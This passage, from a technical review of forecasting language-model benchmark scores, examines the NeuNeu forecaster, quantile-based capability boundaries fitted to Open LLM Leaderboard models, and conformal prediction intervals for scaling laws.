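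The logistic law is a weak baseline on most of these tasks, though. On MMLU, it barely beats a forecast that always gives the average score in the training data. Hu and colleagues describe its access to the true future loss as a strict advantage, but it is also at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the new run's own accuracies, while NeuNeu starts from the first 20% of them.

A curve fitted to many other runs can be consistently too high or too low for a new one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the logistic law overestimates the 150-million-parameter model and underestimates the 1-billion-parameter model. On Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, the errors of both parametric laws are about four times as large as on new seeds. LC-PFN, which unlike the laws uses the new run's early accuracies, deteriorates much less. A forecaster could also use those accuracies by shifting the logistic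 curve to pass through the run's latest score, or by predicting that accuracy will stay the same. Hu and colleagues' comparison includes neither of these simple methods, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a neural network.

### What produces the improvement

Hu and colleagues argue that averaging the loss discards useful information, and they test this with two reduced versions of the network. One, NoLoss, uses only past accuracies and gaps. The other, Average, also uses average token probabilities but not individual ones.

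| Version | MMLU | Nine other benchmarks | All 66 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLoss | 2.11 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| Average | 2.08 | 2.85 | 2.18 |
| NeuNeu | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.99 |

Past accuracies alone reduce the error from 3.56 to 2.11, about nine tenths of the total improvement over the logistic law. The remaining tenth comes from token probabilities, which help more on some benchmarks than others. They cut the error from 0.92 points to 0.51 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending to a passage, and from 1.38 to 0.74 on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

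The Average version is a poor test of whether averaging over tokens loses information, because it also averages over time. It combines the average probabilities from all past checkpoints into one vector, without recording which checkpoint is the latest. NeuNeu uses the individual probabilities from the latest checkpoint only. The difference between them could come from the token-level detail, from using only the latest checkpoint, or from both. A version that used only the average from the latest checkpoint would separate the two explanations.

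The networks' error bars do not overlap those of the other methods. These bars show the variation between five trainings of each network with different seeds. They do not include the variation that would come from testing on another 18 runs.

### Choosing between two runs

Developers often need to know which of two runs will end up better, and this can be easier to predict than either score. Hu and colleagues take pairs of models with different training configurations, extrapolate both from the first 20% of training, and check whether the forecasts rank the final results correctly. NeuNeu ranks 76.6% of the pairs correctly and the logistic law 63.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

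A simple alternative is to pick whichever run is ahead after 20%. Hu and colleagues compare only methods that extrapolate, but Magnusson and colleagues tested a similar rule. They ranked corpora by the scores of small models, such as ones with 150 million parameters, and this correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried made better decisions for the same compute. The 80% is not directly comparable with NeuNeu's 76.6%, because it is based on average scores over ten benchmarks and each ranking compared models of the same size. Still, the results suggest that the current order of two runs is a stronger baseline than the logistic law.

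The ranking test uses only point forecasts. Intervals could add a warning when two runs are too close to rank, but separate quantiles for each run are not enough to calculate the probability that one will beat the other, because their errors may be correlated. For instance, the network might underestimate both runs on the same benchmark.

### How well the intervals are calibrated

Hu and colleagues report that 77.6% of the true accuracies fell between NeuNeu's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, compared with a nominal 80%. Coverage for NoLoss was 74.6%. They conclude that the intervals are close to well calibrated.

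Coverage that close to the nominal level is good for a neural network, since the wide network in Bai and colleagues' experiments often fell far short of nominal coverage. NeuNeu's network is large relative to 144 runs, and a third of its test runs come from other model families.

However, 77.6% is a pooled figure. The appendices break down errors by forecast horizon for the 1-billion-parameter runs and plot forecasts for individual tasks, but the paper does not report coverage by horizon, model family, task or tail. Each row of the table below is an invented split that would produce 77.6% overall if every run and task had the same number of forecasts.

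| Split | Coverage in one group | Coverage in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast horizon | 90% for the nearer half of checkpoints | 65.2% for the further half |
| Model family | 85% for the 12 DataDecide runs | 62.8% for Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid |
| Task | 80.4% for the 57 MMLU subjects | 60% for the nine other benchmarks |

A drop in coverage for other model families is the most plausible of these, because the network learned its interval widths from DataDecide runs alone. The effect of the horizon is harder to guess. The gap is one of the inputs, so the network can learn to widen its intervals for later checkpoints, but a run also has more time to depart from the patterns in the training data. The large number of forecasts helps little with such questions, since they all come from 18 runs and errors within a run tend to be correlated. Conformal prediction could adjust the widths to bring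 pooled coverage to 80%, but that alone would not equalise coverage across groups.

The pooled figure also combines misses at both ends. Of the 22.4% of results outside the interval, half could be below it and half above, or the split could be 17.4% below and 5% above. A team that wants to stop disappointing runs early cares mainly about the lower end. If 17.4% of results fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile, disappointing results are 1.74 times as common as the forecast implies.

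Coverage also doesn't show whether the network gives wider intervals to harder forecasts. If all errors followed one normal distribution with NeuNeu's average error, a fixed band of ±3.2 points around each median would cover 80% of results. But the average error is 0.51 points on HellaSwag and 5.28 on BoolQ. If errors were normal on each benchmark, the fixed band would cover nearly every HellaSwag result but only about 37% of BoolQ results. It would cover about 79% of MMLU results, so it would still do well in a pooled test.

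Hu and colleagues say the intervals let developers distinguish confident forecasts from uncertain ones. To establish this, one would need to check that errors are larger where the intervals are wider, and that the intervals have a lower pinball loss than a fixed band for each task.

The rival methods do not provide this comparison either. As fitted here, the logistic and broken scaling laws each produce a single number without an interval. Hu and colleagues could have built intervals from the quantiles of each law's past errors on each task. LC-PFN outputs a full probability distribution, but the paper does not report the coverage of its intervals.

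## How high can models with a given training compute score?

NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a run that has already started. Before a run starts, a team may have only a compute budget and a target score. Whether the target is realistic depends on both the pretraining budget and post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Teams with equal budgets can therefore get very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of released models to estimate how high the best ones score at each level of pretraining compute. The paper calls this curve a capability boundary. The curve estimates only the 0.98 quantile, so it does not provide the lower end of a prediction interval.

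### Why the 0.98 quantile

A curve through the mean would describe the typical released model, and many released models are casual experiments. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, most models fell well below the best achievable score. A least-squares curve followed these weaker models and was too low at high compute, while a curve fitted with pinball loss at τ = 0.98 stayed close to the true upper edge.

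The maximum has a different problem, because it depends on how many models people released. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.5 above it. A curve through the maxima would therefore rise at compute levels where people released more models. It would also follow individual outliers. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 0.36. On hard mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 0.48 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce real improvements and that an isolated spike may come from leaked test questions.

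Anyone can also check a quantile's coverage on new models, 2% of which should score above the boundary. The paper's summary describes the boundary as the best performance "reliably achievable" with a given training compute, but a team whose post-training were like a random draw from the released models would need 35 independent attempts for an even chance of beating it, and 114 for a 90% chance. A skilled team should do better than a random draw, but the data do not show how much better. The boundary is therefore more useful for identifying implausibly high targets than for setting targets.

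### Many models from few base models

The main data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. It provides 4,576 models, of which 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute as 6ND. They range from about 3×10^20 to 10^25 FLOPs. Each has scores on six benchmarks:

- IFEval, on following explicit instructions
- BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
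- MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics
- GPQA, the graduate-level science questions
- MuSR, on reasoning over long stories
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU

A fine-tuned model is assigned the training compute of its base model, so all versions of one base model have the same compute value. In the period up to June 2024, ten base models had at least ten versions each on the leaderboard, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accounted for over two thirds of the ten models' versions.

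The boundary at a given compute level may therefore reflect one developer's pretraining recipe as much as the amount of compute. By Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val's rule of thumb, reliable error bars on a 0.98 quantile with four fitted constants would require 3,000 to 4,000 independent models. The full dataset is that large, but its models are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller. The tests over time use even fewer models because they fit the curve to one period at a time.

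### The curve and its estimates

With z for the base-10 logarithm of compute, the boundary is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

This curve has the same S-shape as the logistic curve from loss to accuracy, but it maps compute directly to the score. The constant y₀ is the score at very low compute, L is the total rise, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The fit requires β to be at least zero, so the boundary cannot fall as compute grows, and it keeps y₀ and y₀ + L between 0 and 1.

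The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOPs, roughly the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The medians come from an unsigned reanalysis that refitted the same curve to the released data at τ = 0.5. It also reproduced all six boundary estimates to within 0.0005.

| Benchmark | Capability boundary (0.98 quantile) | Median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.828 | 0.538 | 0.290 |
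| BBH | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.155 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.539 | 0.206 | 0.333 |
| MuSR | 0.535 | 0.420 | 0.115 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.315 | 0.109 |

The differences between the columns are largest on IFEval and MATH. Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that post-training raised scores much more on these two benchmarks than on the other four. A team aiming for a high MATH score can predict little about its model's result from training compute alone.

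### How smoothing raises the boundary

The estimates are not quite 0.98 quantiles, because Zhang and colleagues smooth out the kink that pinball loss has where the score equals the forecast. For a score y and boundary q, with u = y − q, the smoothed loss is

ℓ(u) = (1/κ)·ln(1 + e^(κu)) − (1 − τ)u

As κ grows, the first term approaches u for scores above the boundary and zero for scores below it, so the loss approaches the ordinary pinball loss. The paper uses κ = 50, at which the two losses differ by at most ln 2/50, or about 0.014. Zhang and colleagues describe them as visually indistinguishable away from the kink. But the average pinball loss in their fits is only about 0.004, and the few models near the kink largely determine a high quantile.

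#### What the smoothed loss estimates

Consider a single forecast q for a group of models with the same compute. The average loss is smallest where its slope in q is zero, which means

average of 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(y − q))) = 1 − τ

With ordinary pinball loss, each model would count as 1 if it scored above the boundary q and 0 if it scored below, and the condition would put a share 1 − τ of models above q. With the smoothed loss, a model exactly on the boundary counts as 0.5, one 0.02 below it counts as 0.27, and one 0.05 below it counts as 0.08. Models just below the boundary therefore count partly toward the 2% allowance, so q has to move up.

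Let ε be noise from a logistic distribution with scale 1/κ, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Each fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(y − q))) is also the probability that y + ε exceeds q. Under the condition, y + ε therefore exceeds q with probability 1 − τ, so the smoothed loss targets the τ-quantile of the score plus logistic noise. At κ = 50, the noise has a scale of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.036.

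Tan, Wang and Zhou (2021) smooth pinball loss in *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* by averaging it over a small random shift. The formula above is the special case where the shift follows a logistic distribution. He, Pan and colleagues (2020) derive the corresponding zero-slope condition for any distribution of shifts in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference*.

The effect is easiest to see when the scores do not vary at all. If every model scored 0.30, every quantile would be 0.30. The smoothed boundary instead has to satisfy

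1 / (1 + e^(50(q − 0.30))) = 0.02

so e^(50(q − 0.30)) = 49 and q = 0.30 + ln(49)/50 ≈ 0.378. It lies nearly eight points above any score that a model has achieved. The next table shows what happens when scores are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of scores | True 0.98 quantile, above the mean | Smoothed boundary, above the mean | Share of models below the smoothed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
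| 0 | 0 | 0.078 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 99.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.219 | 98.6% |

The noise matters more when the scores vary less. Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *qgam*, using a loss of the same form on measurements of acceleration during a motorcycle accident. The acceleration hardly varies in the first ten milliseconds, and a 0.9-quantile curve fitted with constant smoothing lies far above every measurement there.

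Smoothing can also tilt the boundary. *High-Dimensional Composite Quantile Regression* (2022) shows that, for straight-line quantiles, smoothing moves only the intercept if the scatter is the same everywhere. If scores vary less at some compute levels, smoothing raises the boundary more there, so part of the boundary's slope comes from the smoothing.

#### Evidence in the fitted data

An unsmoothed fit with a free constant would have close to 98% of the data it was fitted to below it. According to the reanalysis, the smoothed boundaries fitted to all 3,663 models had an average of 99.4% of the data below them. In fits to single periods, the average coverage was 99.9% on GPQA and 98.6% on MATH. The derivation predicts higher coverage on GPQA because scores at 10^24 FLOPs are much more tightly bunched there than on MATH. Fewer models therefore exceed the curve than the label "0.98 quantile"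 implies.

The bias also affects the estimates. Refitting with κ = 1,000, which is close to ordinary pinball loss, changed the six estimates at 10^24 FLOPs by up to 0.038. Zhang and colleagues varied κ from 20 to 1,000 on BBH and MATH and found that the results on later models changed little once κ was moderate. Both findings can be true because pinball loss at τ = 0.98 hardly penalises a boundary that is too high. Raising the boundary by 0.03 when the models are already below it adds only 0.0006 to the average loss.

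Some smoothing is still a good idea. Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, show that a little smoothing makes the fitted coefficients less noisy but adds a bias that grows with the amount. They derive the amount that minimizes the combined error, which is proportional to the scatter and inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size. For 3,663 independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a curve with four constants, their formula gives a noise scale of about 0.004, a fifth of the 0.02 that κ = 50 implies. Scores from related models carry less information than independent scores, but even for 100 independent scores the formula gives only 0.013. These numbers are a rough guide, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and this example assumes normal errors and equal scatter.

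The fit also includes a penalty of λβ², with λ = 0.001, which discourages steep curves and has more influence than the paper's formula suggests. The paper adds the penalty to the total loss over all models. According to the reanalysis, the released code adds it to the average loss, which makes it 3,663 times heavier on the full data. On BBH, the penalty cuts the slope β from 1.76 to 0.37. Removing it changes the estimates at 10^24 FLOPs by at most 0.024, but the flatter curve could matter more where few models constrain the curve.

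### Tests on later models

To see whether a boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. Alongside the S-shaped curve, they tried three other estimators:

- a constant, which gives the same boundary at every compute level
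- a binwise fit, which divides the models into up to ten groups by compute and gives each group its own constant
- an I-spline, a flexible curve made by adding up pieces that never fall

The table shows averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. Calibration error is the average distance between 98% and the coverage in a group of models with similar compute.

| Estimator | Pinball loss ×1,000, same period | Pinball loss ×1,000, next period | Calibration error, same period (points) | Calibration error, next period (points) |
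|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Binwise | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-shaped curve | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The S-shaped curve cuts pinball loss on later models by 21% compared with the constant, so taking compute into account helps. The curve does as well as the I-spline, which suggests that four parameters are enough to describe how the boundary changes with compute. Its small lead in calibration error is weaker evidence because of how that error behaves at a quantile level as high as 0.98.

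Zhang and colleagues tested only compute levels that appear in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. Their tests therefore show how well the boundary holds for later models trained with familiar amounts of compute, but not for larger runs.

#### The ceiling on coverage error

The target coverage is 98% and coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a boundary that no model beats has a coverage error of only two points, however far above the scores it lies. A boundary that is too low can be off by up to 98 points. The paper's abstract reports that the error on later models stayed below 2% on four of the six benchmarks. For boundaries that may be too high, this result shows only that at least one model beat the boundary on each of those four benchmarks.

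The extreme case is a boundary fixed at 1.0 for every benchmark and budget. It is useless, but its calibration error is exactly 2.0 points in every group. On later models, that is lower than the error of all four estimators in the table, including the S-shaped curve at 2.2.

Pinball loss shows the difference. For a boundary of 1.0, the loss is 0.02 times the gap between 1.0 and the model's score on the 0–1 scale. If the average score were 0.40, the average loss would be 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, about two and a half times that of the S-shaped curve. The constant, which does use the data, also has a higher loss than the curve. Evidence that the boundary is informative therefore has to come from pinball loss, while coverage is mainly useful for detecting boundaries that are too low.

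Chance also affects the calibration error. In a group of 100 independent models, a perfect 0.98 quantile would have two models above it on average, but often one, three or four. Its average calibration error would be about one percentage point in a group of that size, and about two in a group of 30, the smallest the binning allows.

#### Results by benchmark

The paper's main text and appendix show coverage by benchmark and compute level as coloured charts. The reanalysis gives numbers, and reports that the released code and its own independent version produce the same average for each benchmark. These numbers also agree with the paper's account of which benchmarks were stable. The table converts the coverage numbers to the share of models above the boundary, which should be 2%. The first column of numbers is for the models used in the fits.

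| Benchmark | Periods used for fitting | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| IFEval | 0.5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPQA | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On MATH, too many models beat the earlier boundary in all three tests. On IFEval, this happened mainly in the first test, and by the last one almost no model beat the boundary. On the other four benchmarks, the share of models that beat it never reached 2%.

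Those four boundaries started out too high, however. Far fewer than 2% of models exceeded them even in the data used to fit them, so scores could improve without any sign of undercoverage. On every benchmark, later models beat the boundary more often on average than the models used to fit it. This is not good evidence that the boundaries moved on the four stable benchmarks, because any fitted curve does somewhat worse on new data and the shares of models above the boundary on those benchmarks come from a handful of models. But the tests could easily have missed a modest rise.

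Time seems to cause the pattern on MATH and IFEval. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, the difference in average coverage between these two benchmarks and the other four fell from 3.9 percentage points to 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The boundary fitted to the leaderboard remained above the best new scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions again on MATH. This test covers another year of releases but has the same one-sided weakness, because a boundary that new models fail to beat could be accurate or too high.

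### Fewer evaluations

Keeping a boundary up to date means continually evaluating new models, and large models take a lot of compute to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set of models that gives nearly the same curve. They assume that the compute needed to evaluate a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and they limit the total. Their program starts with a few models at the ends and near the middle of the training-compute range. It then repeatedly adds the model with the most improvement per unit of evaluation compute. Improvement is the reduction in the fitted boundary's expected variance, averaged over training-compute levels, plus a bonus for models from levels where few have been chosen.

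About 20% of the full budget performed nearly as well on the next period's models as the full data, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MuSR. The selection uses only each model's size and compute, so a team can choose models before running any benchmark. It assumes that the starting curve is roughly right. The variance formula also treats every model as equally informative about a high quantile, although models far below the boundary provide little information about where it lies.

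### Why mathematics scores kept rising

The drift on MATH was large. In a separate analysis that included the newer models, Zhang and colleagues let the boundary depend on parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on MATH, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOPs, for which the curve fitted to the leaderboard gives only 0.539 on MATH. The two estimates use different inputs and different sets of models, but a planner relying on the leaderboard curve in 2026 would probably have set the ceiling for mathematics far too low.

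One likely cause is better post-training, which had its largest effects on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks on which later models scored above the boundary. MMLU-Pro depends more on factual knowledge, and larger models kept a clear advantage on it.

The mix of base models also changed. The leaderboard had 185 versions of Qwen 2.5 14B in the last period and fewer than ten in each of the first two. If newer base models learned more mathematics from their pretraining data, the boundary would rise even if post-training stayed the same. A boundary based on compute alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

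Leaked test questions could also have raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on two other mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition. All the models were newer than MATH-500, but some were released before the AIME questions appeared in February 2025 and could not have trained on them. If leaks had inflated AIME scores, models released after the questions appeared should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A modest effect remains possible, and the comparison would not detect leaks that raised scores on both tests.

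## Can conformal prediction correct the width of the intervals?

Quantile lines fitted to ten pilot runs cover too few results, and the 0.98 boundaries for released models cover too many. Conformal prediction corrects such intervals by comparing earlier forecasts with their results, ranking the errors, and using the ranks to set the width. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the approach in the 1990s. Its coverage guarantee holds for any forecasting model, even a bad one, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. This is a reasonable assumption for another run of the same kind as the pilots, but not for one 1,000 times larger.

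### Ranking held-out errors

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, a team fits its scaling law to some of its runs and uses the others, the calibration set, only to measure errors. Let n be the number of calibration errors and α the share of results that the interval may miss. The team rounds (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number k and finds the k-th smallest absolute error. The interval extends that far on either side of the forecast.

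For example, suppose nine calibration runs miss their forecasts by 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.1% and 1.5% of the loss. For an 80% interval, k is 8, so the half-width is 1.1%. A forecast of 2.03 then has an interval from 2.01 to 2.05. For a 90% interval, k is 9 and the half-width is 1.5%. For a 95% interval, k is 10, and since there is no tenth error, the interval is infinitely wide.

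*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of the guarantee. If the new run's unknown error and the n calibration errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The result falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is among the k smallest of these n + 1 errors, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The proof doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors or on the quality of the scaling law, though a poor law has large calibration errors and therefore a wide interval.

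#### How many errors an interval needs

An interval built from absolute errors is symmetric, and all its misses could be on the same side. For a two-sided 90% interval that limits the misses at each end to 5%, the team has to rank the signed errors instead, and it needs at least 19 calibration errors. Nineteen errors divide the number line into 20 gaps, and the new error is equally likely to fall in any of them. An interval from the smallest error to the largest leaves out the two outer gaps, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of containing the new error. With 18 errors, each outer gap would have a probability of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit.

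| Nominal level | Minimum errors, symmetric interval | Minimum errors, equal tails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |

A team with ten pilot runs could not reach 19 even if it used all of them for calibration and none for the fit.

An interval built from only 19 errors, the minimum, is also rather unreliable, because the coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. If the errors are independent, about one set in twelve produces an interval with true coverage below 80%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

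#### An average over inputs

The guarantee also holds only on average over the inputs, which here are run sizes, so coverage could still be too low for the largest runs. A team planning one large run would prefer a guarantee at that size, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that if a method guarantees coverage at almost every input for any data distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length wherever the inputs are continuous. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that conformal prediction cannot offer a useful guarantee for each input separately.

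### Correcting quantile forecasts

The basic method gives every run an interval of the same width. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from quantile forecasts instead, so the width can vary with the input. For each calibration case with result y and forecast quantiles q_lo and q_hi, they calculate the score

s = max(q_lo − y, y − q_hi)

The score s is the distance from the result to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative if the result is inside. The correction Q is the k-th smallest score. The new interval runs from q_lo − Q to q_hi + Q, so it is wider than the original if Q is positive and narrower if Q is negative. The same proof by ranks applies, with these scores in place of absolute errors.

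In the earlier example of a forecast by Hu and colleagues' network, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles were 0.62 and 0.74, and the model's actual result was 0.70, so the score s is −0.04. If the result had been 0.77, s would have been 0.03. If the calibration set gave a Q of 0.01, the next forecast with the same quantiles would have an interval from 0.61 to 0.75.

Romano and colleagues tested the correction on 11 standard datasets, each split at random 20 times, with a nominal level of 90%. Interval lengths in the table are relative to the average absolute value of the predicted quantity.

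| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for the mean, split conformal | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| The same, with widths scaled by estimated local error | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Quantile neural network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile neural network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile random forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile random forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |

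The correction brought the coverage of both quantile methods close to 90%, and it shortened the intervals even where coverage rose. Romano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shorter intervals. The uncorrected intervals were sometimes too wide, and a negative Q narrows them. The researchers could also choose the levels of the underlying quantiles by cross-validation, since the correction restores coverage whatever the starting levels.

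"Conformalized Quantile Regression" also describes a version that corrects each end of the interval separately. This version guarantees the miss rate in each tail, but it increased the average length of the neural network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. The extra width would be worth accepting for a team that uses the lower end of a forecast to decide when to stop a run.

#### What the correction could do for the two applications

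Hu and colleagues' intervals had 77.6% coverage at a nominal 80%, so they would need only a small correction. Finding enough calibration cases would be harder, because the many forecasts from each run are correlated and each run should therefore count as one case. Runs from DataDecide would also be a poor calibration set for other model families such as Pythia.

For the capability boundaries, a one-sided correction would use the score y − q, where q is the boundary, and would need at least 49 calibration models at the 0.98 level. On GPQA, 99.9% of the models used in the fits were below the boundary, so the correction would probably lower it. This would remove much of the upward bias from smoothing, provided that all versions of one base model stayed on the same side of the split. It would not correct for change over time. On MATH, 7.0% of models released in the next quarter scored above the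 first boundary, and those models were not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

The correction also adds the same amount at every input. In the earlier example of two quantile lines that cross, the interval was 0.012 wide at 10^20 FLOPs, but by 10^23 its ends had swapped places and its width was −0.006. A correction of 0.005 at each end would make the widths 0.022 and 0.004. The ends would be back in the right order, but the interval would still be narrowest where the forecast is least certain.

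### A claim of validity at larger scales

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply split conformal prediction directly to extrapolation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They take any fitted scaling law, measure its errors on a log scale, and use the ranked errors to set the interval width. On simulated data resembling the Pythia models, their 90% intervals covered 89.7% of results at scales beyond the calibration range. Least-squares intervals with a nominal level of 95% were narrower and covered only 61.3%.

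Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write that the method is valid for any scaling law "without distributional assumptions". This is correct in that the ranking argument works whatever the shape of the error distribution, but it still requires exchangeability, which is an assumption about the joint distribution of old and new errors. When the test runs are larger than the calibration runs, this means assuming that the law's percentage errors follow the same distribution at the larger scale. A simulation can be built to satisfy this assumption. The abstract does not give the calibration and test scales, so we can't tell what extrapolation distance the 89.7% applies to.

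The earlier wrong-floor example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a team has 100 pilot runs, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOPs, that lie exactly on the refitted Chinchilla law. The team sets the loss floor to 1.70 instead of 1.817 and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the excess loss. If it picks its calibration runs at random, none of their errors will exceed about 0.5% of the loss. At 10^23 FLOPs, the line gives a loss of 1.97, but the true loss is 2.03, about 3.0% higher. The conformal interval misses the true loss by a wide margin, even with a million calibration runs from the same range.

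#### Why least squares did badly

Extrapolation distance alone cannot explain the 61.3%. If the line is correct and the errors are independent and normal with equal scatter, a textbook 95% prediction interval has exactly 95% coverage at any distance, because its width grows with distance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that least-squares intervals cover too little whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the training residuals, but the shortfall must come from something else, such as a wrong formula or errors that are not normal.

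Another possible cause is the type of interval. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi refer to least-squares *confidence* intervals, which leave out the new run's own scatter and can therefore cover too few results even within the range of the data. They also report "joint" coverage. If this means that the results at all the test scales must fall inside their intervals, a low figure is less surprising, because ten independent intervals, each with the correct 95% coverage, would all contain their results only 60% of the time. The comparison is a good reason not to trust least-squares error bars far from the data, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem extrapolation causes.

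### Calibrating on shorter extrapolations

Bryant and Liu make the calibration errors more relevant by measuring them on extrapolations. Their own scaling law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with the most compute or data, and the two exceptions led them to look for a way to quantify the uncertainty of a forecast. They reject bootstrap intervals for this purpose, since these show only how much the fit itself varies. Their procedure has seven steps:

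1. Sort the runs along the axis to be extrapolated, such as compute.
2. Make a cut 40% of the way up the list.
3. Fit the scaling law to the runs below the cut.
4. Divide the runs above the cut into slices of 10%.
5. Predict the loss of every run in every slice.
6. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss.
7. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat steps 3 to 6, stopping once the cut passes 85%.

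The procedure pools the errors from all ten cuts and takes their 95th and 5th percentiles. Suppose these percentiles are 0.02 and −0.01, and the law fitted to all the runs forecasts a loss of 2.03. A positive error means the forecast was too high, so the lower end of the interval is 2.03 × e^(−0.02) = 1.99. The upper end is 2.03 × e^(0.01) = 2.05.

These errors, unlike those from a random split, include any bias that appears when the law is extrapolated beyond its data. If a law has consistently predicted too high a loss, the interval shifts downwards and may lie entirely below the point forecast. The width also reflects how well a law suits a dataset. For the 10% of runs with the most compute, Bryant and Liu's law had a typical log error of 0.008 on the Chinchilla data but 0.183 on small models trained on children's stories. Every law they plotted had wider intervals for the stories.

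#### Why the guarantee no longer holds

The errors are not exchangeable with the error of the new forecast, partly because the procedure uses the same runs repeatedly. Bryant and Liu hold out the top tenth of the 245 Chinchilla runs for testing, which leaves about 220. These produce about 830 errors, but the errors come from only about 130 different runs, those above at least one cut. The largest 33 runs are above all ten cuts and produce 40% of the errors, so a few badly tuned large runs could determine one end of the interval. The ten fits also share most of their data. The number of independent errors is therefore far below 830, and the formula for k does not account for this.

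The fits below the cuts also use only 40% to 85% of the runs, while the final forecast uses all of them. Having fewer runs makes the constants less certain, which tends to make the calibration errors too large. For a target just beyond the data, the interval could be wider than necessary.

For a distant target, the larger concern is that the calibration errors come from shorter extrapolations. With pilots evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOPs, the procedure's longest extrapolation, from the 40% cut to the largest pilot, covers 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the average covers about 0.6. A target of 10^23 FLOPs is three orders of magnitude beyond the largest pilot.

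In the wrong-floor example, the moving cut can produce an error of at most about 1.1% of the loss. This is twice the largest error from a random split but well below the 3.0% error at the target. If the team scaled up the 1.1% in proportion to distance, it would get only 1.9%. The pilots would have to span five factors of ten to include a single error at a distance of three factors of ten.

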